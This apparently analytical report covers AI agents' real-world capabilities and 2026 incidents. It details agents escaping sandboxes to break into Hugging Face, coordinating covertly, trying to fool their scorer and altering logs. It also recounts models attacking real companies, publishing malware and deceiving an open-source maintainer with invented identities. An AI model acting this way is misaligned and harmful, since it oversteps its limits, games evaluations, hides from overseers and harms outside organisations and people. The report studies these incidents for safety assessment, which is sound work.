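Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into expected horizons on METR's scale, then compared these with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Naam thinks benchmarks leave out the messiness of real work because their designers favour tasks that a machine can mark. Naam also thinks the gap is widening, because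 OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

The best reply is that the two kinds of horizon probably measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the project. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and that the models performed as the contractors' times would predict. If OpenAI's task lengths are the times of researchers who already know the code, adjusting by the same ratio would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

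Success rates in company records could also be low for other reasons. Some of the tasks may be impossible, or described too badly for a person to complete, whereas METR tries to remove such tasks. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and they probably choose harder ones as agents improve, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam's 33-fold figure compares real work with an extrapolation, so an error in converting the index to a horizon would change it.

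This reply explains much of the gap, but it also means that a horizon based on outsiders leaves out knowledge of the project, which is part of what makes a person effective. An agent that matches a contractor over 27 hours may match a maintainer over only a few hours.

Task length also seems to matter less in real work than on METR's tasks. With a β of 1, a model that succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks should reach 80% on tasks of nearly 40 minutes, but in Naam's figures it reaches 80% only at 12 minutes. Success therefore seems to rise slowly as real tasks get shorter, which suggests that many failures have causes other than length. The large difference between monitoring training runs and writing serving code also suggests this.

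A small trial at the research group Epoch AI, which publishes the capabilities index, supports Naam's general point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong gave six models tasks from the group's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

### Breaking into a simulated network

Agents have done far better at some targets that sound harder. Evaluators test hacking ability safely with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports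 that both OpenAI models compromised the hardest range in every completed run, with no human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised that range.

Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the April range, and its designers did not plant a way in. Both models had to find their own routes and did original security research along the way. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost of a run by this model was $168. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate under these conditions is likely above roughly 78%.

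The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than intended. No one was actively defending the network, so a noisy or clumsy attempt had no consequences, whereas in a real company it might have prompted someone to disconnect a machine or reset the passwords. The test therefore shows that the models can find and follow a long route through a hardened network, but not whether they could do so while someone was trying to stop them.

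Results on real products are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, includes challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

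### Running a shop

A shop is a more open-ended target than a network because it has no final state and its customers have aims of their own. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent looked for suppliers, set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic staff. In the first round, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and customers talked it into discounts.

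Anthropic reported on a second round in December 2025. Newer models ran the shop, with better tools and a procedure that made them check prices and delivery times before answering customers. The shop now mostly made a profit, and it expanded to New York and London. But people could still mislead the agent. It was ready to agree in advance on the price of a large onion purchase until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

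The models in both rounds are now old, so the trial is weak evidence of how often a current agent would make such mistakes. Anthropic also changed the tools and procedures along with the models, so the better results do not measure the models' progress alone. An assessor who wants to know what an agent can achieve has to consider its tools and procedures as well as its model.

### Which targets are within reach

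The strongest agents can now reach many targets that would take a skilled outsider a working day or longer, if they get quick, clear feedback and can fail along the way without serious consequences. These targets include working code, faster programs and, in at least one simulation, control of a hardened network that nobody was monitoring. Agents are much less reliable when the work requires inside knowledge of an organisation, or when other people can exploit their mistakes. They do worst when nobody can quickly tell a good result from a mediocre one.

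Some dangerous targets are easier for agents to reach than harmless ones. Agents get unusually clear feedback when they try to break into a computer, because a password either works or doesn't. They are worse at choosing a sensible research programme, which is harmless by comparison.

A low success rate also offers less protection than it may seem to. A model with a 9% chance of success on each attempt would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, if the attempts were independent. They usually aren't, because a model that lacks a necessary skill tends to fail the same way each time. But an attacker with many possible victims needs only one that the model has the skills to attack. Repetition doesn't help a shopkeeper in the same way, because one bad contract can wipe out the profit from many good sales. Before treating a short horizon or a low score as reassuring, an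 assessor should therefore find out what the agent would lose by failing and whether anyone would notice a failed attempt in time to prevent the next one.

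## A worked case: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked them to do this. It is the best-documented case of agents entering systems nobody had sent them into, because two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and chains of thought. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research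 group.

### The test the agents were taking

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for several days. It meant to isolate each one from the internet and from the other agents. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Both models ran without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have.

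Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that in 30 to 40% of the programs, nobody can retrieve the flag through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were nearly 50 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a solved one. Part of the difference arises because an agent stops once it solves its task, while one that is stuck keeps working and has longer to come across other agents.

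### From the first notes to the rebuilt message board

The behaviour began during training, two months before the intrusion. On 12 May, an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking other agents to supply it, in a shared service that OpenAI ran so that agents could install software. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to write their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

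In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the software service. A security alert the next day led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

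OpenAI finally stepped in because the agents had used the service so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. Over the next two days, the company closed the route to administrator control and rebuilt the service. The rebuild unintentionally erased the messages on the agents' board. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not realise that the board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

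The board was back the next day, after an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt service. On the evening of 8 July, that agent posted a request for ideas, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

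### The intrusion and its discovery

Agents had internet access again by 8 July. On 9 July they took over an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company and used it as a base for work outside OpenAI's network. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. Agents spent the rest of that day trying to open accounts and asking for access to private datasets, mostly without success.

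Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose its files, including more powerful credentials. Another agent reproduced the result, and hundreds dropped their other work to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on one of the company's servers. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on dozens of servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud and messaging services.

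At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment. Nobody has explained why, but Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. The attack's 11 most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Activity then fell sharply, although the remaining agents copied source code early on 13 July. Hugging Face locked them out later that day.

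Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Meanwhile, agents were breaking further into OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a group of its research servers. A security alert that day led OpenAI to the agents. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its part publicly on 21 July.

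The agents did less damage than their access might suggest. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Fortune (2026) reports that the company later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Most had failed, and the agents had issued destructive commands only as dry runs, which show what a command would do without carrying it out. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical review, had the impression that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

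### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board started, an agent joined that had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to it. The attack on Hugging Face had other leaders, including the agent that had first run commands on the company's servers, and they assigned parts of the attack to different agents.

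The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. A teammate had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to write the file. The teammate looked up how another agent had handled a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal and went ahead when none replied.

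On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing messages cryptographically so that readers could check who sent them. At least 19 agents signed 429 messages that day. At least one reader acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Agents that put their own tasks at risk

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. For example, the agents tried to learn how the automated scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and was about to shut down. Several agents therefore arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had shut down. This could not help them and might have disrupted their own scoring. The main organiser had other agents recruit volunteers, mostly agents with little budget left.

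In a different experiment, an agent tried to force its computing environment to reset, which some agents hoped would help them cheat. It promised to report back but never did. Over the next ten minutes, other agents became worried, declared the loss permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

These agents often had less to lose than it seems. Many believed they had already disqualified themselves by looking at an answer they were not supposed to have. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment, then agreed because it judged its chances to be close to zero. The agent that first proposed the experiments on the scorer removed its own version minutes before submitting because it thought the risk to its task was too high. Even so, many agents shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents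 using others' work without contributing.

### Agents that refused

The agents usually understood that they had gone beyond their task. Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of transcripts and found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the test. Doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

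A few agents did refuse. OpenAI quotes two that saw what was happening on the board and decided to stay out, and reports that others acted to stop transfers of private data. Another agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials.

In the clearest example of a limit that held, one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, so it asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first one complied. Such limits could be narrow, though, since the agents would have sent the email from an application they had already hacked.

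No agent is known to have alerted a person. An automated search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report and did not look for one. The refusals had no effect outside the group, although an assessor might have expected at least one of the about 1,200 agents on the board to raise the alarm.

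### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within an hour of the first post, one agent suggested a way to derive the flag, which served as the answer, for any task without carrying out the attack. Another agent, which had actually captured its flag, later confirmed that the derived flag matched the captured one.

The agents did not expect these answers to count. They had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a check on whether an agent used the specified flaw, and they inferred that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a derived flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so agents could have submitted the derived flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, for example by replacing the program they had to attack with an easier one.

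The agents turned to Hugging Face mostly for clues. They hoped its private datasets would contain records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scoring worked. Some also thought the scorer itself, or the programs they had to attack, might run on the company's servers. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their chains of thought when they joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

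| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever might turn up | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

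When the model chose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI gives the second reason more weight, calling the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. The two reasons are hard to separate because the same records could have served both purposes. But many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, which makes the scorer the more likely main reason. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely, so the order of the reasons is more reliable than the exact numbers.

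The agents' interest in credentials and infrastructure is an example of an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps with many other goals. Several agents had no clear idea how the attack would help with their tasks. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that even records of failed attempts might contain new ideas, and that it had plenty of budget left to help the others.

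The effort did not improve the agents' scores. By 13 July, they had found no general way around the check they imagined, and the intrusion had given them no useful information about the scorer.

### How reliable the record is

Some central facts do not depend on interpreting the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face and OpenAI separately detected different parts of the activity. When they compared their findings, both had identified the same stolen credentials and the same outside account that the agents used for storage.

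The scale is also well supported. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. To test how complete the transcripts were, they took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the agent that wrote each one, and identified the likely author of 99. They concluded that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the board's activity between 7 and 13 July, and that most of the gaps came from missing parts of individual transcripts.

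OpenAI limited the independent investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the first notes in May and for the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network. The investigators also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The investigators had only six days on site, over three visits, and could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that any removal important to their conclusions is disclosed. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they kept in mind that a harsh experience might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

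The investigation's greatest weakness is probably that AI did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

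This matters more for motives and scruples than for the number of messages, which simple text searches can count. If the analysis was too charitable, the agents may have deceived people more often than the report suggests. Some agents had also altered records of their actions in at least 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators could have missed others.

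### Evidence that the agents were steering

When OpenAI rebuilt its software service, the agents' old routes stopped working. This unintentionally set up the basic test of whether agents have an aim, which is whether they find another way when one is blocked. Within two days, agents had found new routes to the internet and to one another.

But the agents of 8 July were new runs, so no single agent lost its route and recovered. The founder of the main board did not know about a smaller board that other agents had started a few hours earlier. The new agents shared a research model with those before the rebuild, and OpenAI had trained that model while the first board was in use. The rebuild is therefore evidence of a tendency in the model, which OpenAI traces partly to training that rewarded similar behaviour. Such a tendency is harder to deal with than one persistent agent, because stopping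 a run does not remove the tendency from the next one.

Individual agents changed course too. When Hugging Face rejected connections from OpenAI's servers, agents looked for other ways in. The main organiser assigned agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's network and the programs it had to attack. They found none, and the organiser then seemed to abandon the attack on Hugging Face. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, however, so it may simply have run out of budget. If it did abandon the attack, that would suggest that breaking into Hugging Face was only a means of reaching those programs.

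People set the goal of passing the test. The agents chose to break into Hugging Face to achieve it, although some were also following requests from other agents.

The intrusion adds to the evidence from simulated networks because Hugging Face was a real company with a security team. The team evicted the agents about two days after they first ran commands on its servers, but by then the agents had taken credentials and source code. Most of the agents had stopped before the team locked them out, so the case does not show how the full group would have coped with defenders who were fighting back.

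The group's size was an important part of its strength. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone, because a lone agent cannot run an experiment that ends its own run and then use the result. They did not test this, and they are unsure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### Evidence of the limits

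The group often worked against itself. In one case, an agent kept blocking others' work on Hugging Face's servers and ignored their requests to pause. In another, an agent asked everyone to hold off but later found that someone had overwritten shared files anyway, so its next job would have run the wrong code. Several agents confidently predicted when their computing environments would next reset, and others rushed their plans because of a prediction that proved wrong.

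The agents' most consequential mistake was their false belief about how the scorer worked. When they attacked a server, they learned within moments whether a step had worked, so they could try thousands of steps and keep the few that succeeded. But they could not see how an answer had scored, so nothing corrected their belief. If they had known how the scorer worked, most of them could have submitted the flags they had derived and stopped before the attack on Hugging Face began.

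The group also depended on OpenAI to keep it running. After many runs ended on 12 July, messages about Hugging Face dropped off, and the remaining agents did not rebuild the attack to its earlier size. But on 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software service.

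## Reading the other recorded incidents and how often they happen

For most incidents other than the Hugging Face intrusion, an assessor has only an account from the organisation that ran the agent. It helps to check who set the target, what the operators allowed, what the agent knew when it acted, and how many runs the investigators searched to find the incident.

What an incident shows can depend on who chose the target. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. But people chose the victims, and they told the agent that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. The campaign shows how much of an attack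 an agent could carry out in 2025, and how a false story could get it to cooperate. It is weak evidence of whether agents go beyond what their operators want, because these operators wanted the break-ins. In the incidents below, the operators did not want anyone outside the test to be attacked.

### Anthropic's test runs

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into three organisations' real systems. In each run, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The prompts did not limit where the models could look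 for the flag.

Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. After failing to get the flag from its fictional target, it found a real company with nearly the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and copied data from its systems. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account.

An internal research model was targeting a test machine, which shut down on schedule. The model searched for the machine, concluded after long reasoning that the internet it had reached was a replica, and broke into one company's system. It stopped when it recognised the company's name.

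Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers install code from, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen outside machines installed it instead. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that check new packages for malware. One of the machines leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security firm's database.

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the models' own conduct would be at fault. It based this judgement partly on the models' written reasoning, which often described the real internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew the judgement and wrote that it should not have relied on the models' statements alone to make such strong claims about their beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning,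 in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and partly to recklessness.

### Finding out what the agent knew

The September analysis relied heavily on resampling. The investigators restarted a model from a chosen point in its transcript, changed the evidence it saw, and counted how often it still took the harmful action.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, one item at a time, they judged that 79% of the items probably came from real systems, so the model could evidently recognise the signs. But during the run, it had clearly attributed only 1% of the items to real systems.

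Recognising that the target might be real also made little difference to what Mythos 5 did. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way. When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

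Permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior more than evidence that the company was real. The model acted against the company in 69% of unaltered replays and in 67% of replays with added evidence that it was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. A prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

The research model's decision to stop was unusual. When Anthropic replayed up to ten further actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped by itself, though it warned that the comparison was not controlled. The replays show that a single run can be misleading, whether the agent behaves well or badly in it.

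The replays in these experiments start in the middle of a run, so some of the bad behaviour may come from the model continuing a pattern already in its transcript. In longer replays, another model invented the outside systems' responses. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the individual percentages.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes tests in which the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The institute did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

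Most belonged to one sustained effort in which an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which is software that anyone may inspect and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

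AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It also found no attempt to break out of the sandbox, so the case was not an escape like the Hugging Face intrusion. The institute considered the case new because the agent aimed deception at a real person without being instructed to deceive. It could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, and described the evidence as mixed.

### From a count to a rate

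Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the institute repeated the exercise, chance alone would probably give a somewhat different number, so the rate needs an interval. One standard method, the Wilson interval, works well for small counts:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.082 and n = 122, the formula gives 9.5% plus or minus 5.0 percentage points, or about 4.5% to 14.4%. Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments.

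The average hides large differences between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

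So 8.2% is an average that depends on how often the institute ran each model, not the rate of any particular one. If it had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less, the overall figure would have been higher. The zero in the third row is also consistent with a true rate of several per cent.

The true uncertainty is wider than these intervals because the formula treats each run as independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used what it had left, so one bad run may have made others more likely. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval for the overall rate would be about 3.6% to 17.8%.

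### Why the rate does not carry over to ordinary use

Anthropic's first search gives a much lower rate than the UK figure of about 1 in 12. It found six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Most of that gap probably comes from the choice of runs. Anthropic counted every test run in which it thought a model could have obtained internet access, whatever the task, while every UK run had open internet access and one of two hard hacking challenges.

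Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. By then it knew of a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, so the apparent rate fell almost 3,000-fold even though the number of known incidents had gone up. Such a rate means little unless the runs in the denominator gave the agent a reason and an opportunity to overstep.

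The UK conditions differed in most important ways from ordinary use, such as asking an agent to tidy a spreadsheet. The institute had asked the agents to attack something, given them difficult targets, removed safeguards that customers' versions have, and monitored the runs with general security tools that could not stop an action in progress.

That doesn't make the rate in ordinary use zero. The rate is how often an agent gets into a situation that invites overstepping, multiplied by how often it then oversteps. Anthropic tried to estimate the second number with simulated software, data and operations tasks that an agent could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. The behaviour therefore also occurs outside hacking tests.

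Suppose one ordinary task in 1,000 blocks an agent in this way, and the agent tries to get around the block 15% of the time. That would be 15 attempts in every 100,000 tasks. If only one task in 100,000 presents such a block, it would be 15 attempts in every 10 million tasks. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions in its simulated hacking tests arise in deployment. It also warns that its simulated rates are probably too high, because the AI model that ran the simulations tried to provoke bad behaviour.

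### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, covers a wider range of work. It lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scored each for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

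The catalogue is relevant to ordinary use because METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and believes that most of the 24 cases from public documents happened during real work. Another 18 cases came from METR's own tests of what models can do, and companies shared the remaining two anonymously.

The catalogue can't show how often incidents happen, though. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, and included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. An AI agent searched for the public cases, and METR kept those with enough detail. Twenty-one of the 44 incidents come from documents that Anthropic publishes about its models. Those documents describe incidents in some detail, so their share of the catalogue may reflect Anthropic's openness as much as its models' conduct. A company that published nothing would not appear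 in the public part.

The scores also warrant some caution because Claude Opus 4.7 graded where each incident fell within its severity level, and seven of the incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7 itself. Many public descriptions were short, which made grading harder.

Even so, the cases share a pattern described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

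### Were these just badly configured tests?

In Melanie Mitchell's reading, the models in the 2026 incidents hacked because people had told them to in flawed or permissive environments. That reading applies directly to these tests. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct "genie behavior", which suggests granting a wish without regard to what the wisher meant. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to advertise the developers' products. A stunt seems unlikely in the UK case, because a government body detected the agents' activity and the software platform GitHub confirmed that it had broken GitHub's rules.

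Faulty tests, the simpler objection, explain a good deal of what happened. Anthropic's models would not have reached anyone if the test environments had been sealed as intended. The company also gave the models a false description of their surroundings and set no boundary for them. In some of the UK runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended scope.

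Some of the models would also apparently have stopped if they could. In the fourth Anthropic incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into an outside system before its budget ran out. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working option to stop, the model abandoned the task every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A model with its own goal of breaking into companies would probably have continued.

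But a fault in the test cannot explain why models behaved so differently in the same test, so the difference must come largely from the models. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33%, Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%.

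The objection also doesn't explain what some agents did after they had reason to stop. Opus 4.7 knew that it had reached a real company but hardly ever asked whether it had permission. When the investigators asked who had authorised the attack, it conceded in every sample that no one had permitted its actions. Mythos 5 identified the moral problem with its plan before carrying it out. The instruction to find a flag explains why Opus 4.7 kept searching, but not why it so rarely raised the question of permission, which it answered correctly as soon as someone asked.

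Deceiving the maintainer is even harder to attribute to configuration, because the institute had opened the internet connection on purpose and nobody had asked for invented identities. AISI also found that agents overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions to solve the task as intended, so an impossible task may make such behaviour more likely but was not necessary for it.

In Anthropic's simulated hacking task, every model that acted harmfully had correctly described at least part of its situation as fake. This still counts in the models' defence, since they harmed no real people. But Mythos 5 used the same reasoning on the real internet, where it was wrong. Anthropic suggests that training in simulated environments may have biased its models toward concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

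Clearer instructions would help, but they may not be enough for long runs. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within scope immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 40% when three turns separated the reminder from the action. An assessor who learns that an operator stated the rules should therefore ask when the operator stated them and how much the agent had done since.

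### Incidents nobody looked for

Even if faulty tests have led people to make too much of the known incidents, counts of incidents can be too low, because an incident is recorded only if somebody looks. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact.

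Its first search was also incomplete, because it missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access, including the incident involving Opus 4.6. That break-in happened in January 2026 but was found only in August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR.

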